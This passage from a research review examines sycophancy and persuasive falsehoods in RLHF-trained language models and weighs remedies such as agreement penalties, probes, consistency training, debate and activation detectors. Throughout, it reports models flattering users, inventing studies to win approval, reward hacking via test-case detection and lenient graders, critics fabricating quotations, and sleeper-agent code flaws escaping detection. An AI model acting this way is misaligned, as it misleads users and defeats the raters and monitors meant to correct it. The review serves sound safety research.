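But although the two behaviours share an origin, measuring one may reveal little about the other. Even tests of different forms of sycophancy give conflicting results. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to objections about mathematics and medical advice, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which tests whether models validate people and accept their framing when giving personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the benchmarks measuring different behaviours. As a similar example,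 they cite GPT-5, which OpenAI said it had made less sycophantic but which remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

The effects on people can differ too. Ye and colleagues describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues, with 3,285 participants, that separated a chatbot's validating language from its one-sided presentation of facts. Both count as sycophantic, but validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think well of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

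*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes the same argument about remedies. Two models with identical sycophancy scores may be failing for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict, and a fix for one may not help the other. Researchers who rely on a single score can therefore choose the wrong fix. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal directions for agreement and praise, which also supports this argument.

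Sophistry may also need to be divided, into deliberate and accidental kinds. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had scored 99.3% at spotting flawed programs from the sleeper agents, on a measure where 50% is chance. A similar detector did no better than chance on flawed programs from their own RLHF-trained model. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has to detect its trigger before inserting a flaw, which leaves a signal in its activations, while the other model's activations may have contained no sign that its programs were wrong. If so, results from models told to deceive, like those in the misconception experiment, may not apply to models that mislead people by accident.

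The broad term seems reasonable for discussing why training on approval goes wrong, but a poor name for what an experiment measured. For example, Frantzi and colleagues describe how a model could seem, through its manner, to share someone's outlook while arguing for a position that the person rejects. The experts in the survey gave indirect deference and warmth an average of 0.14, close to neutral, and a false argument against the user's view would not count as sycophancy. Such a model could pleasantly talk Ben into a false belief and still score low on sycophancy.

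## Remedies aimed at agreement, and their effect on convincing falsehoods

A model that stops agreeing with users' mistakes could still persuade them of new ones. Most remedies for sycophancy reduce the influence of the user's view on the answer, and when the user asks an open question, there is little such influence to reduce. The researchers who tested the remedies below did not measure whether people believed the model's false claims more or less afterwards, though others may have. A direct test would give hurried raters the model's wrong answers to open questions, from before and after the remedy, and compare how often the raters judge them correct. Without such a test, the effect on sophistry can only be inferred from how each remedy works.

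### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose taking points off answers that agree with a false view. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts where the user's stated or implied view is false, training would use the corrected reward

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

and on all other prompts it would use the original reward. The aim is to stop training from making agreement more common while changing as little else as possible. Among all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that this penalty produces it:

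$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting answers. Ordinary training multiplies the total weight of agreement by $m_1$ and that of correction by $m_0$. The penalty divides the weight of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, so both groups are multiplied by the same factor and keep their original shares. If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training already reduces agreement, so the penalty is zero.

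In the example of the man worried about arthritis, the model initially agreed with him 30% of the time, and the reward model scored agreement 1 and correction 0. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 2.72 and $m_0$ is 1, so the penalty $\lambda$ is 1. The penalty lowers the score for agreement to 0, the same as correction, and the rate of agreement returns from 54% to 30%. The woman stated no view, so the penalty doesn't apply to her prompt, and wrong answers with invented evidence still rise from 10% to 28%.

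Invented evidence can also spread on the man's prompt, despite the penalty. Suppose that the 30% of agreeing answers consists of 25% bare agreement, which scores 1, and 5% that cites an invented study and scores 2. Training without a penalty would raise agreement to 60%. The formula gives $\lambda = 1.25$, which brings it back to 30%, but answers with the invented study end up at 11%, about twice where they started. The penalty takes the same number of points off every agreeing answer, so the more convincing ones keep their lead over the rest. (It still helps, since without it they would have reached 21%.)

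The penalty is also a limited remedy for sycophancy. It prevents an increase but does not reduce the original 30%, although a developer could choose a larger $\lambda$. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts, which only stops *average* agreement from rising. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, average agreement fell slightly, so the single penalty would be zero, even though the model had become much worse on a third of the prompts.

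Someone also has to know that the user's view is false. That is easy for training questions with known answers, but for those a developer could reward correctness directly, which would also count against invented evidence.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They warn that any detector of agreement will make mistakes, partly because people can convey a view through selective framing, and that a policy may learn to exploit those mistakes. Sycophancy could then become something closer to sophistry. A model penalized for saying "you're right" might instead support the user's view by choosing evidence that favors it, much as the booking assistant learned to talk users out of trips once a filter removed its false confirmations.

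### A detector inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a penalty of this kind. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophantic answers from the reward model's activations as it scored them. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They chose the multiple so that, on a set of poems, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

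For the test, OpenChat-3.5 gave feedback on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often each opinion made the feedback more positive than it was without one. The measure of sycophancy was the gap between the rate when the user liked the poem and the rate when they disliked it. When the ordinary reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers, this gap widened as the number of answers grew, but it narrowed when the penalty was added.

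This is good evidence that the penalty works for choosing among finished answers on one task. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because training can move the model towards answers that the probe misjudges. In the paper on in-context updating, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad trained a similar probe on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong option. The probe classified about 99% of answers correctly when they reworded the suggestion, but only 51% when the user objected after the model had answered. Its scores still ranked sycophantic answers above others fairly well (0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is chance), so a penalty based on the score would still be somewhat useful even where a fixed cut-off fails.

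Papadatos and Freedman suggest that small labelled datasets could extend the method to other unwanted behaviours. Extending it to invented evidence looks harder, because the text given to the reward model may contain no sign that a study doesn't exist, whereas it did contain the user's opinion of the poem. Another reason for doubt is that the detector Wen and colleagues tried on their own model's flawed programs did no better than chance, although it used the policy's activations rather than a reward model's.

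### Training on contrasting examples

An older remedy changes the training examples but not the reward. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic as they grew and as they learned to follow instructions. The models even agreed with sums that they could otherwise identify as wrong. The researchers used public language tasks to generate examples that trained the models to give the same answer whatever the user's opinion. According to Papadatos and Freedman, this reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research but did not carry over to questions about politics or philosophy.

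Even a remedy that worked perfectly would only ensure that Anna and Ben hear the same answer, which could still be false and cite the same invented study.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to treating both problems with one method. The researchers studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. To add jargon, for example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers then trained the reward models further, adding pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as the worse answer.

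Averaged over the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

Jargon and vagueness are both somewhat related to sophistry. In the terms used for Anna and Ben, jargon may raise $L$ by making an answer sound better supported, while vagueness lowers $d$ by making a claim harder to disprove. But the rewrites were not meant to turn true answers into false ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model would learn to penalize an invented study. The researchers also built separate pairs for each feature, so their averages don't show whether pairs about agreement would also have reduced the preference for jargon.

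The method takes human preference as its standard, which limits how much it can reduce sycophancy. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that matched them perfectly would have no overall preference for the more neutral answer. It would still favor sycophancy less than the commercial models tested as judges, which chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time.

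### Changing the raters

Other proposals concern the people whose choices train the reward model. One is to have strangers, rather than the users who asked, judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, but they have not tested it.

On an open question, the change should have little effect on sophistry, because a stranger who doesn't look for the study is about as easy to fool as the woman who asked. On the man's prompt, it could make invented evidence *more* valuable. Suppose he is like Anna, 30% of strangers are like her, 70% are like Ben, and nobody checks anything.

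| Reply to the man | Approval if he rates it | Approval if strangers rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare "X", which is false | 100% | 30% |
| "X" with the invented study | 100% | 100% |
| Bare "Y", which is true | 0% | 70% |
| "Y" with an honest four-to-one argument | 100% | 100% |

The invented study adds 70 points to the false reply's approval when strangers rate the replies, but nothing when the man does, because he would have approved the false answer anyway. If 30% of the strangers like Ben discovered that the study didn't exist, the false reply would still get 79%, which is more than the true answer gets without an argument. The honest argument does at least as well as the invented one, so using strangers as raters rewards arguments in general. Whether that leads to sophistry depends on how often the model has a good honest argument and how often raters check.

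### Rebalancing the claims

*From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends drawing raters from a more representative pool and balancing the data they produce. Developers would sort comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, what it is about and how open the user seems to disagreement. They would then reweight the data so that the pressure to agree does not fall mainly on claims that need correcting. The Meta researchers did not train a model on data balanced this way.

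An invented example shows how reweighting comparisons could help. Suppose that 80% of comparisons involve valid claims, where the agreeing answer wins 70% of the time, and 20% involve invalid ones, where it wins 40% of the time. Agreement then wins 64% of comparisons overall, and a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would score it 0.58 higher than disagreement. If the developers increase the weight of the invalid claims until they make up two thirds of the total weight, agreement wins exactly half and the score difference disappears. However, this reward model also stops favouring agreement with users who are right.

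The method relies on raters preferring correction when the claim is invalid. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement even with invalid moral claims, so giving those comparisons more weight would make the problem worse.

Rebalancing would also miss the woman's question, because it sorts comparisons by whether the *user's* claim is valid, and she made no claim. If a rater preferred the answer with the invented study, that preference would keep its full weight. To reduce that weight, developers would also have to label the claims in the answers.

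### Training a model to be consistent

A sycophantic model gives different answers to the same question depending on what the user believes, so training it to answer consistently is an obvious remedy. In *bias-augmented consistency training*, the model answers a neutral version of a prompt and learns to give the same answer when the prompt contains a biasing cue, such as the user's opinion. A related method, *activation consistency training*, makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike.

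In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested these and five other consistency methods on models they had deliberately given bad habits. To produce sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' solutions to arithmetic problems, using only examples where the user was right. Many of these models also confirmed wrong solutions, the kind of overgeneralization that rebalancing is meant to prevent.

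| Method | Change in reward hacking | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training | −48.5 points | +10.0 points |
| Activation consistency training | −55.2 points | +18.8 points |

Across all the methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking fell in 63%. Reward hacking in this study included writing code that recognizes the test cases and choosing a lenient grader. These tricks can work without anyone believing a falsehood, so the fall in reward hacking is not evidence that sophistry also fell. The results do show that a remedy can reduce one bad behavior while increasing another.

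Africa and Mani think that consistency training tends to remove unstable habits and strengthen stable ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacking varied a lot. The models were also sycophantic before consistency training began, so their answers to neutral prompts, which served as the training targets, were often sycophantic too. Africa and Mani say this explains why their results differ from earlier work by Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions, so the danger may be small for a typical assistant.

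When a model invents a study, the title and figures may change each time it answers. A method that keeps only answers that agree with one another might therefore discard some of these details, but it would keep a false conclusion that the model reaches every time.

Bias-augmented training could even replace sycophancy with sophistry, because it would teach the model to give the man the same answers it gives the woman. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the trained model agrees with him 54% of the time. Of all its answers to her, 39% are wrong, and 28% are both wrong and supported by invented evidence. If he received her answers, he would hear the false claim less often, but most of the remaining false answers would come with an invented study that made him surer of his mistake. A test that compares the two prompts would detect no sycophancy.

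### Editing a finished model

Researchers can also change a trained model directly, which gives better evidence about which behaviours change together. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal directions for agreement and praise, and measured how cleanly they could change one without the other. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, steering along the direction for agreeing with false claims changed that agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

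Vennemeyer and colleagues could still steer each behaviour selectively after removing the directions for the other two. Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" as if it were one thing, which Vennemeyer and colleagues explain by noting that a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with several behaviours and so shifts them all. A broad intervention may therefore reduce both agreement and praise, but a fall in one doesn't guarantee a fall in the other. They didn't study invented evidence, but if a fix for agreement can leave even praise unchanged, there is little reason to assume that it would remove persuasive falsehoods.

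The pruning experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad shows that such an edit can reduce sycophancy but also have drawbacks. They set 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million of the candidates. On prompts worded like those used to select the weights, Llama 3.1 8B gave way to the user on 37.5% of questions, down from 57.4%. When users objected after the model had answered, the share fell from 84.7% to 48.6%.

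But the model also shifted less towards the right answer when a reliable source corrected one of its mistakes, with the shift falling from 6.14 to 2.86 in log odds. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the same weights were selected again. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1%.

This side effect could matter for sophistry, because a model that has cited an invented study may be slower to withdraw it when a search result shows that the study does not exist. Pruning also did not consistently reduce other forms of sycophancy. The rate of overly positive feedback on users' work stayed at about 49–50% in Llama and rose from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen2.5 7B.

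An instruction in the prompt reduced deference to bare opinions more than pruning did, at least in Llama. When the prompt told Llama to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing, it gave way 21.8% of the time instead of 57.4%, but its trivia accuracy fell from 62.4% to 37.2%. In Qwen, the same instruction hardly changed how often the model gave way to bare opinions (from 51.3% to 48.3%), yet trivia accuracy still fell from 39.6% to 22.4%.

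The instruction helped much less when the user attached a reason. Llama then gave in 79.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% without the instruction. Some of these reasons were hardly arguments, and one just asserted that the wording of the question ruled out the other options. The model is the one being persuaded here, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would persuade people. It matters more for AI judges, since a judge that has learned to discount the user's opinion could still accept a worthless argument.

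## Remedies aimed at checking, and their effect on agreement

A rater who can tell that an answer is false has no factual reason to approve it, whether it repeats their own belief or cites an invented study. Better checking could therefore reduce both sycophancy and sophistry. The evidence is stronger for sophistry, because researchers have mostly tested these remedies on prompts in which nobody states a view. Two experiments with human judges, however, did record what the judges believed beforehand.

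### Rewarding correct answers

The most direct remedy is to stop using approval as the reward. As a control for their main experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had after training on approval.

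The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing because its reward depended only on the option it chose, and many raters said they were unsure. With the programs, raters became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The dispute over the main experiment matters less here because the comparison is between two rewards.

The running example gives a similar result. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. At $\beta = 1$, agreement with the man worried about arthritis falls from 30% to 14%. For the woman who asked an open question, correct answers rise from 60% to 80% and answers with invented evidence fall from 10% to 5%. A quarter of the wrong answers she gets still include invented evidence, as before training, but inventing evidence no longer earns a higher reward.

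Wen and colleagues did not measure agreement. Rewarding correctness can even teach a model to agree with users, as in the arithmetic experiment, where the hints in training were often right. To prevent this, developers would have to include many mistaken users in training. Checking only the conclusion against an answer key would also give full credit to a true answer supported by an invented study.

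### What a check has to expose

Most questions have no answer key, so someone has to judge the answers. Developers can give that judge more time, a source or a critic, but it matters whether the check shows that an argument is bad or that its conclusion is false. Suppose Anna and Ben have both read the invented X-ray study. A check could show them that the study was invented, give them an honest four-to-one argument for the truth, or do both.

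| What the check adds | Anna's belief in the false claim | Ben's belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93%, approves | 60%, approves |
| The study doesn't exist | 70%, approves | 20%, rejects |
| An honest argument for the truth | 78%, approves | 27%, rejects |
| Both | 37%, rejects | 6%, rejects |

Either kind of check is enough for Ben, but Anna needs both. If the model had agreed with her without citing anything, there would be no study to expose, and only an argument about knuckles could change her mind.

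A tool that marks fabricated quotations, like the one in Chandna and colleagues' prompts, provides the first kind of check. A rater with the source and enough time to read it could also find the right answer, which would correct Anna as well. But extra time helps only if raters use it, and a rater who already agrees with an answer may see little reason to check the source.

### Critiques written by models

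The simplest way to add a critic is to have another model comment on the answer once. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In some runs, a critic also explained why it agreed or disagreed with the answer.

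They tried five pairings of models. In three, the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two, the critic did not significantly change the judge's performance. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed little, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's comments. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as treating the criticism as testimony. Because the two conditions were always present or absent together, the experiment can't show which one matters more.

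Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques also helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents solutions with annotated errors for this kind of research, describes evaluators who found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques. People may be slightly more accurate when they assess critiques instead of answers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), they were 53% accurate when they assessed a model's answers to Chinese university-entrance mathematics questions, and 56% when they assessed its critiques.

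The judges in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues did not see a user's opinion, so the effect on agreement can only be inferred. A critic that disputes the conclusion should help Anna as well as Ben, but one that only finds a bad citation may not change Anna's approval. A judge that accepts criticism without checking it is just agreeing with the critic instead.

### Debate before judges who start out wrong

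In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the passage a question was about. The advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that debate helps partly because the debaters find evidence for the judge.

More recent experiments examine what happens when the judge starts out mistaken. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants answered a specific question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

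In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so the groups' final figures differ by less than their changes do. When the researchers combined the participants' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Voting can cancel out scattered mistakes, but it would do little about a misconception that most of the voters share.

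In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 participants to judge claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream beliefs and half were sceptical of them. They judged the claims in 448 debates and in 448 sessions with a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a side the researchers had assigned. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

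The adviser was not sycophantic, because its side did not depend on the judge's view. But it sometimes repeated the judge's mistake by chance, which shows what an agreeing adviser does to someone who is wrong. (The debate figures below are calculated from the published rates of changed answers.)

| Judge's first answer | What the judge heard | Judges correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | An adviser repeating the error | 18.9% |
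| Wrong | An adviser arguing for the truth | 74.7% |
| Wrong | A debate | about 45% |
| Right | An adviser arguing for the truth | 89.6% |
| Right | An adviser arguing for a falsehood | 49.3% |
| Right | A debate | about 85% |

When the adviser argued for a falsehood, it persuaded about half of the judges to abandon a correct answer. Only about 15% did so in debate, which is good evidence that an opposing argument protects people from persuasive falsehoods.

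Debate's results were weaker for judges who started out mistaken. It corrected more than twice as many of them as an adviser that repeated their error, but fewer than an adviser that told them the truth. Averaged over true and false advice, the single adviser corrected about 46% of them, roughly the same share as debate, so debate's advantage over that adviser came from judges who were right to begin with. Among sceptical participants, debate's 4.7-point lead in final accuracy was not statistically significant.

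In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debaters did not know what the judges believed. In RLHF, the user's view is often in the prompt, so both debaters could tailor their arguments to it.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. When they told judges to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A judge given such instructions may just be following them, so it is a poor substitute for a person who is sincerely mistaken.

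The AI judges also changed their answers to agree with one another. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. In panels of seven copies that did not have to reach a consensus, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong (16.5% versus 8.6%). In panels of different models, those who were wrong changed more often, so the variety of judges seems to matter more than the number.

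### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and used debate to supply the reward. The same model played solver and critic, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without the critic and 77% with the answer key. It then stayed near its peak instead of falling as it had without the critic, and the judge remained better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

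Training a critic to expose sophistry can produce more sophistry. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding earned it nothing. Without a word limit, its critiques became very long and it won almost every debate, since the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. With a weaker judge, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

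Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, and the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than with a single solution. Showing the judge a rival answer may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least when the judge is a language model and neither answer points out the other's mistakes.

They leave sycophancy to future work. A critic that always opposes the answer would attack an answer that agreed with the user's false belief, but it would also attack one that corrected the belief. If the judge leans towards the user's view, the correction would be easier to discredit.

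### Answers that a weaker model can check

*Prover–verifier games* train a model to write answers that are easy to check. A prover writes solutions, and a weaker verifier estimates whether they are right. The prover sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, which gives the verifier practice at catching errors. Ideally, the verifier accepts all the prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution.

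Kirchner and colleagues (2024) applied this to school mathematics, but their model reached only 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained purely to be correct. They called the loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by training one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver's answers were 57.0% accurate and the translated ones 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method.

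A verifier that never accepted a wrong solution would be a strong defence against sophistry. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated answers easier to check, so the benefit for human raters is unknown.

The method should do less to reduce agreement with users' false claims. The translator keeps the solver's answer, so if the solver agrees with a false claim, the translation will too. Clearer working may make the error easier to find, but a reply of only "yes, you're right" has no working to check.

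### Raters who see the error and approve anyway

All these methods are meant to change what the rater believes about the answer. They should reduce both sycophancy and sophistry when a fact can be settled and the rater cares about getting it right. But a supportive rater who knows the user is wrong and chooses the agreeing answer out of kindness would have no reason to choose differently.

In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 raters share the man's misconception and all choose the answer that agrees with him. The other 40 know better, but 24 of them also choose it because it sounds kinder, so 84% of raters prefer agreement. If perfect checking corrected the 60 raters' misconception, and they then chose as the other 40 do, 60% would still prefer agreement. A reward model trained on those choices would score the agreeing answer 0.41 higher than the correcting one, enough to raise agreement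 from 30% to 39% at $\beta = 1$. On the woman's question, perfect checking would probably remove the invented study's advantage.

It is unclear how many raters are like this, although many of the crowd-workers in the misconception experiment seem to have been mistaken rather than kind. Developers could help by asking raters whether an answer is correct instead of which answer they prefer. Judges in the debate experiments were asked about correctness, so the results may be somewhat better than ordinary preference ratings would produce.

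Checking also helps less when no fact settles the question. Suppose a user asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother. A critic can mention the brother's side, but it can't prove that a supportive answer is wrong, so the rater may go by their own leaning. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to have much more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive or sycophantic ones in such cases.

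### Detectors that read a model's activations

A detector that reads the model's activations might avoid the rater's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues tested one built from two short exchanges in which the assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other gives a direction, and the detector measures how far a new response's activations lie along it.

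This method had caught the sleeper agents' flawed programs almost perfectly. For their own RLHF-trained model, Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and searched over many settings, but even the best version did little better than chance.

Detectors of false statements can also miss sycophancy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A classifier trained on one of these subjects generally worked on the others.

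For the sycophancy test, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They collected cases where the model switched to the user's answer and matched them with cases where it kept its own. The classifiers scored about 0.55 on these cases, where chance is 0.5.

A classifier trained on all the datasets, including the sycophantic answers, did well on every one. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the classifier had to be trained on examples of sycophancy to find it. Post-training seems to have made the problem worse. Classifiers trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

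These results are ambiguous because the users claimed qualifications such as a doctorate in mathematics. A claim of expertise may really have changed the model's estimate of the answer, in which case the detector would be right not to find a lie. The classifier trained on sycophantic examples might then be detecting deference rather than dishonesty.

The two failures may also have different causes. Llama gave a different answer when nobody expressed an opinion, so it had some relevant knowledge, which the programming model may have lacked. A detector trained on the programming model's own errors might do better, but Ying and colleagues did not test convincing errors of this kind, so their success with joint training may not extend to sophistry.

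### Evidence for each remedy

In the table, "measured" means researchers tested a relevant effect, often in a narrow setting. "Inferred" means the likely effect follows from how the remedy works, and "unknown" means the effect is unclear even from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Agreement with a mistaken view | Convincing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for agreeing | Inferred: stops training from increasing it | Inferred: little effect, and they may still spread |
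| Sycophancy detector in the reward model | Measured: less slanted feedback on poems | Unknown |
| Training on contrasting examples | Measured: lower on similar questions | Inferred: little effect |
| Pairs that exaggerate jargon, flattery and other features | Measured: smaller reward-model bias, averaged over five features | Unknown |
| Strangers as raters | Inferred: lower if they don't share the misconception | Inferred: little effect on open questions |
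| Rebalanced comparisons | Inferred: lower if raters prefer corrections | Inferred: little effect |
| Consistency training | Measured: often higher in models that were already sycophantic | Inferred: consistent falsehoods may remain |
| Pruning weights | Measured: lower, but the model also resists good corrections | Unknown |
| Instruction to consider the claim first | Measured: much lower in Llama, little change in Qwen | Unknown |
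| Reward for correctness | Measured: can teach a model to follow wrong hints | Measured: far fewer misled raters than after training on approval |
| More time and the source | Inferred: lower if the source settles the question | Inferred: lower if raters use them |
| Model-written critiques | Inferred: lower if they dispute the conclusion | Measured: AI judges accepted fewer wrong answers in three of five pairings |
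| Debate before human judges | Measured: corrected more mistaken judges than an adviser repeating their error | Measured: misled fewer judges who began with the right answer |
| Debate during training | Unknown | Measured: an AI judge became harder to exploit on mathematics |
| Answers that a weaker model can check | Inferred: little effect on whether the model gives in | Unknown for human raters |
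| Detectors of false statements | Measured: near chance without sycophantic training examples | Measured: near chance on one RLHF-trained model |
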